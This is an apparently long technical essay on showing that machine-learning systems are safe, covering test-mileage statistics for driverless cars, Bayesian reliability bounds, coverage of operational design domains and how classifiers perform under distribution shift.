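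### Test miles for driverless cars

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. They compared the cars with US drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a car would have to drive to support three claims at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
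|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the car has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went on sale.

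In the mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) called the assumption of only 100 cars silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but a fleet of that size would already be in public use, so its miles could not inform the decision to release it. Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, defended the 100-car calculation as a best case because it assumes that the car and its surroundings never change. In his view, a claim that fails even under this assumption is plainly too optimistic.

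Driverless fleets have since driven some of that distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites disclosures by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The company reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026.

These miles are enough to show a large difference in injuries. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles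 were also 92% lower than for the general driving population, and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance. Kalra and Paddock's much higher mileage for injuries is what is needed to show a 20% improvement. If the injury rate is halved, their formula gives only about 16 million miles.

Even a record of 200 million miles with no deaths would not show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as the average driver. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over that distance, and there would be an 11% chance of none. The fall in injuries does not show that deaths have fallen too, because the mix of crashes has changed. Crash types that have fallen less than average now make up a larger share of the total, and some types are deadlier than others.

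The comparison also depends on the choice of benchmark. The national figures include motorcycles and all types of road, while Waymo's miles come from a few cities. Kusano and colleagues corrected for vehicle type, road type and crashes people never report, but such corrections are uncertain. The human death rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

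Most importantly for a new city, these results are averages over the places, weather and software versions covered by the miles driven. They are weak evidence of how the fleet will perform in a city with heavy snow if it has hardly ever driven in snow.

### When the profile changes

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector works in clear air 99% of the time, where it fails once in a million uses, and in fog 1% of the time, where it fails once in a thousand. Its overall failure rate is

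0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one use in 91,000. The owner then moves to a foggy valley, where 20% of the uses are in fog. The rate becomes

0.80 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.20 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴

or about one use in 5,000. The detector now fails 18 times as often, although it is no worse in fog or in clear air than before.

Tests on the old profile could easily have missed this weakness. To claim a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁵, the maker needs 150,000 tests without a failure. Only 1,500 of those tests would be in fog, so the detector has about a one in five chance of passing them all. If the maker ran 150,000 tests on the valley's profile instead, 30,000 would be in fog, and the detector would fail about 30 times.

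In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. But if testers know the classes of input and how common each will be, they can at least calculate a worst case. Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo have studied bounds for systems whose test profile differs from their operational profile. A simple version for a test without failures goes as follows.

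Let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i, pᵢ the unknown failure probability in that class, and wᵢ its share of future use. The chance of passing every test is about e^(−Σnᵢpᵢ). At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any combination of pᵢ that makes this less than 5%, so Σnᵢpᵢ is at most 3. The future failure rate, Σwᵢpᵢ, is highest if all the failures are in the class that has the fewest tests relative to its future use. The bound is therefore

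failure rate ≤ 3 × max(wᵢ / nᵢ)

Fog accounts for 1,500 of the detector's tests and 20% of its future use, so the bound is 3 × 0.2/1,500, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. This is 20 times weaker than the original claim because fog is now 20 times as common. The bound is only moderately cautious, since the true rate is about half of it.

The calculation also assumes that the detector's failure rate within each class stays the same. If the valley's fog is thicker than the fog in the tests, the bound may be wrong. Every class that will occur in use needs at least one test, because if nᵢ is zero, wᵢ/nᵢ has no finite value and the tests provide no useful bound.

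### Conservative Bayesian inference

By the time a car reaches public roads, its developers have checked its safety systems and run it in simulation, and they would like this work to reduce the test mileage they need. Bayesian statistics allows this if they can first describe their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution. But they may choose a convenient distribution whose shape implies things they do not know, and when failures are rare, that choice can determine the result.

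Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The developers state only what they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal. Among all the distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

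Let ε be the goal, θ the developers' initial confidence that the car meets it, and p the less demanding rate that they want to demonstrate. If the car drives n miles without a failure, the least favourable distribution puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is about 100 times safer, at 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Developers who start with 90% confidence need about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95%. Those who start with 50% need about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, and those who start with 10% need 476 million.

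A single death raises the mileage needed from 69 million to about 1.6 billion for developers who start with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car's failure rate can fall below some floor, because a tyre or an engine may always fail, and suggest 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an illustration. Since the developers did not say how far below the goal the rate might be, the least favourable distribution now puts all their initial confidence at the floor. A car at that floor would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car's rate is higher. The developers could reduce the mileage only by defending a more specific belief about the rate.

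This method adds the assumption that the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come partly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Strigini wrote in 2025 that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

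The basic method also assumes a constant failure rate, which a move to a new country or a major software update could change. Zhao and colleagues treat the rates before and after such a change as two linked unknowns. If developers have good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more demanding, the miles driven before the change still provide some evidence about the rate after it. They need separate evidence for that belief, and the foggy valley example shows how it could be wrong.

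Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. They show that analysts who try to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

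One way to use these methods is what Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with limited operation, where it can be reasonably confident of avoiding accidents for a short period, and expands as it accumulates safe operation. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company with no prior evidence would have to expand gradually. After 19 million miles without an accident, it could be 95% confident of avoiding one for only the next million.

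### Simulating rare events

Simulation lets engineers create dangerous situations much more often than they occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. Most simulated miles are uneventful too, so researchers use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they would normally occur and then corrects the results for the difference.

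Let p(x) be the real probability of a situation x and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each simulated failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is the average over all N runs:

failure rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose a cyclist suddenly pulls out in front of a car on one journey in 100,000, and the car hits the cyclist in one of every 100 such cases, so the collision rate is one in 10 million journeys. Engineers need about 100 collisions to estimate this rate to within 20%, which would take a billion ordinary simulated journeys. If they make a cyclist pull out on every run, they need only 10,000 runs. They then count each of the 100 collisions as 1/100,000 of a collision and divide the total by 10,000 runs, which gives the same rate of one in 10 million.

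Engineers often do not know in advance which situations are dangerous. With the cross-entropy method, they run a batch of simulations, pick those that came closest to failure, and make similar situations more likely in the next batch. After several rounds, most runs come close to failure.

These methods save a great deal of computing, but they assume the simulator is accurate in rare situations, where engineers usually have the fewest measurements to compare it with. They also assume p(x) is right. If cyclists in another city pull out ten times as often, the collision rate will be ten times higher. Salako and Muhammad cite *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) for the argument that tests built from traffic scenarios need firmer statistical grounds for deciding when to stop and for estimating how much risk remains and how closely the simulation matches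 reality. More runs cannot correct for a missing scenario, since a simulator without cyclists will never show a collision with one.

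## Defining the operating domain and measuring its coverage

Engineers define the operational design domain (ODD) of a system or component by listing its conditions of use. If nobody lists cyclists, the simulator will contain none. The list also lets engineers measure coverage, the share of those conditions that their tests or training data include.

### Writing an ODD

Engineers start defining an ODD by listing its parameters and the values each may take. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues group the parameters for aircraft into conditions outside the aircraft, such as wind or ice; quantities that describe its flight, such as altitude and pitch; and the health of its equipment, such as whether a sensor has failed. Where it matters, engineers also state how often each value occurs.

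Ranges alone are not enough to define an ODD, because parameters depend on each other. Suppose a delivery robot's ODD allows temperatures from −10°C to 35°C and any snowfall from none to heavy. These ranges allow heavy snow at 35°C, which doesn't occur and needs no testing, so the engineers add a rule that snow falls only near or below freezing. They may also exclude conditions that do occur, such as ice on a steep hill, but then something has to keep the robot off icy hills.

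The domain of a whole product usually differs from that of its learned component. Kaakai and colleagues use "operational domain" for all the foreseeable conditions in which the product must work. Designers allocate part of this domain to each subsystem as its operational design domain (ODD). The learned component consists of one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. A model's ODD may be smaller than the component's, and the software around the model must then recognise the remaining conditions and handle them in another way.

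### A flight envelope and its data

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with an aircraft's flight envelope, described by altitude and Mach number (speed divided by the local speed of sound). In their example, a learned component helps during take-off. Its specified ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level.

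They then sort the data that the model could meet into categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
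| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same outlier with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing from it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in air of an unfamiliar temperature |

Whether a condition is a corner case or an outlier depends on which operational design domain (ODD) the engineers are using. For example, a take-off at Mach 0.4 and 1,300 feet below sea level is a corner case for the component's ODD but an outlier for the model's.

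Outliers can show that the operational design domain (ODD) is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a component installed on them will operate at speeds up to about Mach 0.5. The designers must either keep it off cargo aircraft or widen the ODD and collect more data.

Novelties are harder to find because they involve a feature that the ODD leaves out. In the example, that feature is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same Mach number can correspond to different speeds, and the model responds to a take-off at Mach 0.3 as if it were at Mach 0.225. Altitude and Mach number are both within their limits, so a monitor that checks only those would miss the problem. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect a novelty in operation, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. A check on the model's output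 may catch an absurd response, but the main protection is to identify the right parameters during development. The specification for Ariane 5's inertial unit similarly left out the trajectory.

### Pairs and triples instead of every combination

Two parameters fit on a graph, but a realistic ODD has many more. With 20 parameters of five values each, the number of combinations is

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion

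For a system with 20 parameters and five values for each, testing every combination at 1,000 tests a second would take about 3,000 years. Using ten values for each parameter instead of five would multiply the number of combinations by about a million.

They can test far fewer if they only need every pair of values to occur together at least once. The 20 parameters form 190 pairs with 25 combinations of values each, or 4,750 in total, and a single test covers 190 of these. Fifty tests are enough to cover them all. To see why, arrange the parameters in a grid of four rows and five columns, and number the values of each parameter from 0 to 4. In the first 25 tests, let *a* and *b* each run from 0 to 4, and give every parameter in row *r* the value

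(a + r·b) mod 5

which is the remainder after division by 5. Any two rows then go through all 25 combinations of values. The other 25 tests do the same with columns. Two different parameters always differ in their row or their column, so at least one batch covers every combination of their values. A similar construction covers all triples in 500 tests.

Records of past failures support this shortcut. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, most software failures depend on one or two parameters, progressively fewer depend on three or more, and all or nearly all depend on at most six. If no failure depends on more than *t* parameters, testing every combination of *t* parameters is in a sense equivalent to exhaustive testing. NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends testing combinations of four to six parameters.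 LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults.

Suppose a car's camera system misses a lorry only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the lorry is white. If each of these three parameters has five values, there are 125 combinations, so 50 pairwise tests would omit at least 75 of them, possibly including this one. Testing all triples would include it, but could still miss a failure that also requires a dirty lens, or one that occurs only when the sun's angle is between two of the five tested values.

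It is unclear how well NIST's rule applies to neural networks. In ordinary programs, each decision often depends on only a few variables, which may be why failures usually involve so few parameters. A neural network typically combines all its inputs in every calculation, so a failure could depend on many of them.

Engineers can also measure how many combinations of conditions their existing data covers. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe ways to calculate what share of the pairs, triples or larger combinations a set of tests includes. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the untested share to help estimate the remaining risk. That share is not a probability of failure because it counts every combination equally, and an untested 1% could include the conditions in which a driver spends most of her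 time.

### Coverage of a collision-avoidance system

EASA wants evidence that test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) of a learned component, but has not specified how to measure that coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a method that reduces the domain to the combinations that matter, then requires data for each one.

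Stefani and colleagues tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the system's inputs into bins: 100 for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest, and 9 for the previous instruction. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

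The method's first step is to merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, but VerticalCAS has so few parameters that this was unnecessary. The other aircraft always flew level in the simulations, so its vertical speed was given a single bin. The previous instruction was left out because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. These two choices left 192,000 combinations.

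Next they used physics to remove encounters that could not become dangerous in the time available. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and a near miss means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that matters, in feet, is therefore

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200·τ/60)

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. With six seconds left, for example, the engineers can ignore aircraft more than 420 feet apart in altitude. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the vertical gap was already widening, which left 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than before.

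They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. Before the physical constraints were applied, the same data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%, so more than two thirds of the combinations in the data were ones the method excludes as unimportant. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but the result shows how little a large amount of data can cover. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

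Most of the reduction came from choices made before the physical constraints were applied. Covering all 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about encounters with an aircraft that climbs towards the pilot's, or about how the system's advice depends on its previous instruction. Stefani and colleagues' claim that their constraints discard no combination relevant to safety is doubtful for aircraft that are moving apart. If the pilot's aircraft is below the other one and descending, a mistaken instruction to climb could create a danger of collision, and the method does not require testing the system in that situation.

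A bin also counts as covered after a single data point, whether or not the system gave the right advice. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and consider coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Coverage and frequency

Data can fill almost every bin and still have the wrong proportions. To check this, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data for each parameter with a target distribution. If P is the target share of a bin and Q is its share of the data, they calculate

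D = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

over all the bins. D is zero if the distributions match. On their scale, a value below 0.05 is excellent and one of 0.5 or more is a failure, though EASA has set no such thresholds.

In the simulation data, the altitude difference filled about 90% of its bins but scored 1.04. Most of the data were within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target extended 2,800 feet in each direction. The same data were rated as good on a second measure, Cramér's V. It is unclear whether the data or the target was at fault, because Stefani and colleagues had based the target on expert judgement. They recommend basing the target on real-world data if possible, then simulations, then physical reasoning, and expert judgement only after these, and recording the reasons for each choice.

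A high D may be deliberate. The driver in the earlier example makes 70% of her stops on dry road, 25% on wet road and 5% on ice. A carmaker that wants its braking software to learn about ice might collect equal amounts of data for all three surfaces. D would be 0.35, which is poor on this scale, but the software would have nearly seven times as much data on ice as it would from a representative set of the same size.

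The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes this trade-off as necessary, because developers must include extra examples of rare cases for a model to learn them. It is the final report of a project by Airbus Protect and two partners for EASA, although its conclusions are the consortium's own. The consortium studied how to assess a dataset's completeness (whether it includes all the relevant cases) and representativeness (whether it includes them in the right proportions). It worked with air traffic control speech, photographs of aircraft damage and a collision-avoidance system for drones.

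The results were encouraging but limited. The MLEAP Consortium found almost no tools designed to measure either property. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect them, but no method it tested could isolate any of these factors. All the methods needed careful interpretation by experts, and the experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. Some common repairs also improve one property but worsen the other. For instance, filling in missing values with statistical estimates makes a dataset more complete but may make rare cases look like common ones.

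Measuring coverage objectively requires knowing the full range and true distribution of real-world conditions, which is generally impossible. The consortium therefore recommends using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, and then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is missing from the data.

### Human categories and the network's behaviour

All these measures depend on categories that people chose. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper by Ryan and McDermid, argues that a neural network may divide the world differently, because it processes arrays of numbers rather than roads and weather. Its examples include street art that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Fog may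 be harder for a driver than for a network, or the reverse. The paper concludes that relying too heavily on a human description of the domain can create false confidence.

One possible answer is to link each item of data to an entry in the ODD. De Gelder and colleagues propose two such measures for automated driving. One is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, which reveals entries with no data. The other is the share of the driving data that fits the defined categories, which can reveal situations that nobody listed. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) adapts their work to the training data of route planners.

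This only partly answers the objection. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures of pedestrians, 60 of whom are pushing bicycles. The network misses half of those 60 and 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is about 1.3%, and the entry for pedestrians looks well covered. The measure of unlisted situations would not reveal the problem, because a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Tracing the data to the ODD would reveal it only if someone had listed these people separately.

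Engineers would do better to look at the network's errors within each entry. If the errors cluster, engineers can look for what the difficult pictures have in common and add it to the ODD. But this works only for cases already in the test data, and someone still has to recognise the pattern.

Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to work out its own domain, then collecting more data only where a gap is dangerous and there is no better way to deal with it. Their paper reports no experiments, and they are unsure whether the idea is feasible. DeepXplore, a method the MLEAP Consortium reviewed, records which of a network's neurons are active for each input. This does not depend on human categories, but an engineer cannot tell from a list of inactive neurons whether to collect more pictures of fog or of bicycles. Retraining could also change the network's domain, and engineers would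 then have to examine the network again.

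## How machine-learning systems perform outside their training data

Developers can't tell how often a network will be wrong in a domain just from how well their data cover it. To measure this, they set aside a random part of the data before training and check the finished network's accuracy on this held-out test set. The result applies to new inputs from the same distribution. It predicts accuracy on other inputs better in some cases than in others, and researchers have measured how well it does so for thousands of networks since 2019.

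### Error rates and gradual decline

In 2020 Lohn asked whether neural networks could meet the failure rates in safety standards. The least strict rate for aircraft is one failure per thousand hours. A network that classifies ten images a second handles 36 million of them in that time. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, the network may make only one mistake in those 36 million images, so its accuracy must be at least

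1 − 1/36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997

The best networks of the time correctly classified just under 90% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was then the standard test of image recognition. To make only one mistake per thousand hours, such a network could attempt no more than one picture every hundred hours. The lowest automotive safety level is a thousand times stricter than that mistake rate.

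Lohn also tested how accuracy declines as inputs depart from the training data. He took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and degraded them in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and patches that hid part of the picture, at ten strengths each. Five standard networks classified them without retraining. In many cases accuracy fell gradually. With one type of blur it fell steadily and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same share of the picture.

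For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a system that turns speech into text. The table gives the percentage of words that the system and human listeners got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Indian accents | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise | 21.6 | 11.8 |

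The system lost more accuracy in noise than people did, but its performance did not collapse. Lohn acknowledged that its training data may have included similar accents and noise, so some of these recordings may not have been out of distribution.

He concluded that neural networks made far too many mistakes for critical uses, even on familiar inputs, but were less brittle than their reputation suggested, because their accuracy declined gradually on unfamiliar ones. The first conclusion has broadly held up. Networks have improved since 2020, but according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and designers have to plan for their mistakes.

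The second conclusion needs more care because each of Lohn's curves averages results over 1,000 pictures. A network may classify one picture correctly up to a certain amount of blur and wrongly beyond it. If that amount differs from picture to picture, the average falls smoothly even though each failure is abrupt. A car's camera faces one scene at a time, so a smooth average does not mean its driver will get a warning.

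### From a safety target to a required accuracy

Lohn's conversion counts every misclassified image as a failure of the whole system, but as he noted, a system can be more reliable than its parts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how much difference this can make, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety target is modest because the pilots also watch for signs. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

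Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time. The system fails if the network misses at least seven images out of 12, which has a probability of

Σ C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This is a quarter of the permitted rate, so an accuracy of 90% per image would be enough. The network would exceed the target only if it missed more than about 12.4% of images. Pai calculates that developers need 26,393 independent, representative test images to measure the miss rate closely enough to tell 10% from 12.4% with a wide margin.

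But successive images of the same sign are nearly identical, and a network that misses the sign in one will tend to miss it in the next. Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He defends assuming independence to set requirements but rules it out for verifying that the system meets them.

A small change to the example shows why. Suppose 1% of signs are so worn that the network misses them in 70% of images, and it misses other signs in 9.4% of images. Its average miss rate is still 10%, so it passes the test on single images. But the system fails to confirm a worn sign 88% of the time, and this alone makes it fail in almost 9 of every 1,000 taxi operations, or 44 times the permitted rate. To discover this, developers would have to test the system on whole approaches to real signs, including worn ones.

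### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Developers who use a test score to predict performance elsewhere assume that slightly different inputs would give a similar score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this assumption by rebuilding ImageNet's test set. They collected pictures from the same photo-sharing site, from about the same years, and paid workers to label them under the original instructions. They then ran existing networks on 10,000 of the new pictures, a set now known as ImageNet-V2. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original pictures, and the best network fell from 83% to 72%. With so many pictures, chance could explain a difference of only about one point. When they did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

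One suspect was overuse of the original test. Researchers had tuned their networks on the same pictures for almost ten years and might have fitted them to those pictures in particular. If so, the newest networks should have gained little on the new set. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

An improvement from 70% to 80% on the old pictures corresponded to an improvement from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that progress on the benchmark was real and that the new pictures were harder for the networks. They could not rule out that overuse of the old pictures had raised every network's score on them by a similar amount.

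Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new set, all correctly labelled, which differed only in how they used each picture's selection frequency. At least ten workers looked at each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who agreed that it showed the category in question. The versions differed in difficulty as a result.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
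|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the whole range between the networks developed after 2012.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traced part of the original drop to this step. Votes from ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. If 90% of workers would select a clear picture and 60% would select an unclear one, both kinds will sometimes get eight votes out of ten. If 80% of the original test pictures are clear, then 87% of the original pictures with eight votes are clear. If only 30% of the new candidates are clear, then 41% of the new pictures with eight votes are clear. Matching the two sets by votes therefore makes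 the new set harder. After correcting for this bias, the researchers could not account for about 3.6 of the 11.7 points.

The correction makes the networks look better, but it also shows how hard it is to tell if two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues were trying to reproduce a documented procedure exactly, whereas a hospital that buys a diagnostic network usually knows much less about how the developer chose the test cases.

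### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on its own test set with its accuracy on a shifted one. They plotted both on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy to a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line:

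Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the conversion, and a and b depend on the shift. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 if the points lie exactly on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures taken several years after the training data. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line rather than off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose that the examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given model uses to separate the classes, so the movement hardly matters. The rest of the shift affects all linear models in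 the same way:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(test accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%, so the first model is still more accurate.

The linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original test data and their accuracy on shifted data depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models learned. If the shift affects a feature that some models rely on, their accuracy can depart from this relationship. The relationship was also weak for a change as simple as adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, where R² was 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

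Even a line that fits perfectly has limited use for a developer about to enter a new market, because to find a and b she needs correctly labelled examples from that market and several models to test on them.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Miller and colleagues found the largest exception in medicine. They trained networks to recognise cancer in images of breast tissue and tested them on slides from a hospital not included in the training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

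A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that in every training slide, cancerous tissue has both an unusual cell shape and a darker stain. Let s measure the shape and c the colour, and suppose a network computes

score = w · s + (1 − w) · c

If s and c are always equal in the training data, every value of w gives the same scores, so the data cannot determine w. At a hospital where colour has no connection with cancer, a network with w near 1 works well, while one with w near 0 performs at about chance. A larger test set from the original hospitals would not help distinguish these networks, because s and c are equal there too.

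Machine-learning models that score almost the same on an ordinary test can perform differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to set their starting weights and order their training data. The classifiers scored almost the same on the ordinary test but differed much more on altered pictures, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

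Developers who retrain a network with the same code and data cannot assume that the new network will behave like the old one on inputs unlike the training data, even if the two have identical test scores. They have to repeat any tests on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues recommended designing such tests around the behaviour that the application needs.

### When the better model is worse

Colour did not affect the test score in the tissue example, but a misleading cue often improves it. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Snow helped identify bears in the training pictures but would be misleading for a dog in winter. Researchers call this kind of link a spurious correlation. If using it raises the test score, a developer who picks the highest-scoring model may pick the one that relies on it most.

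Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, that averages can hide cases in which the models that do best in one setting do worst in another. Such cases had seemed rare in practice because models' average accuracies in two settings, plotted against each other, tend to fall along a rising straight line. The researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to another, as Jarvis explains in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. They then used an algorithm to search for groups of examples on which the best models in the first setting did worst in the second. In some standard benchmarks, such a group made up more than half of the test data from the second setting.

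A model can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate for one group of patients. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of all patients. Model A correctly diagnoses 70% of that group and 90% of everyone else, while model B correctly diagnoses 60% and 95%. Model B's overall accuracy is higher, at 88% against 86%. Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays, where models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

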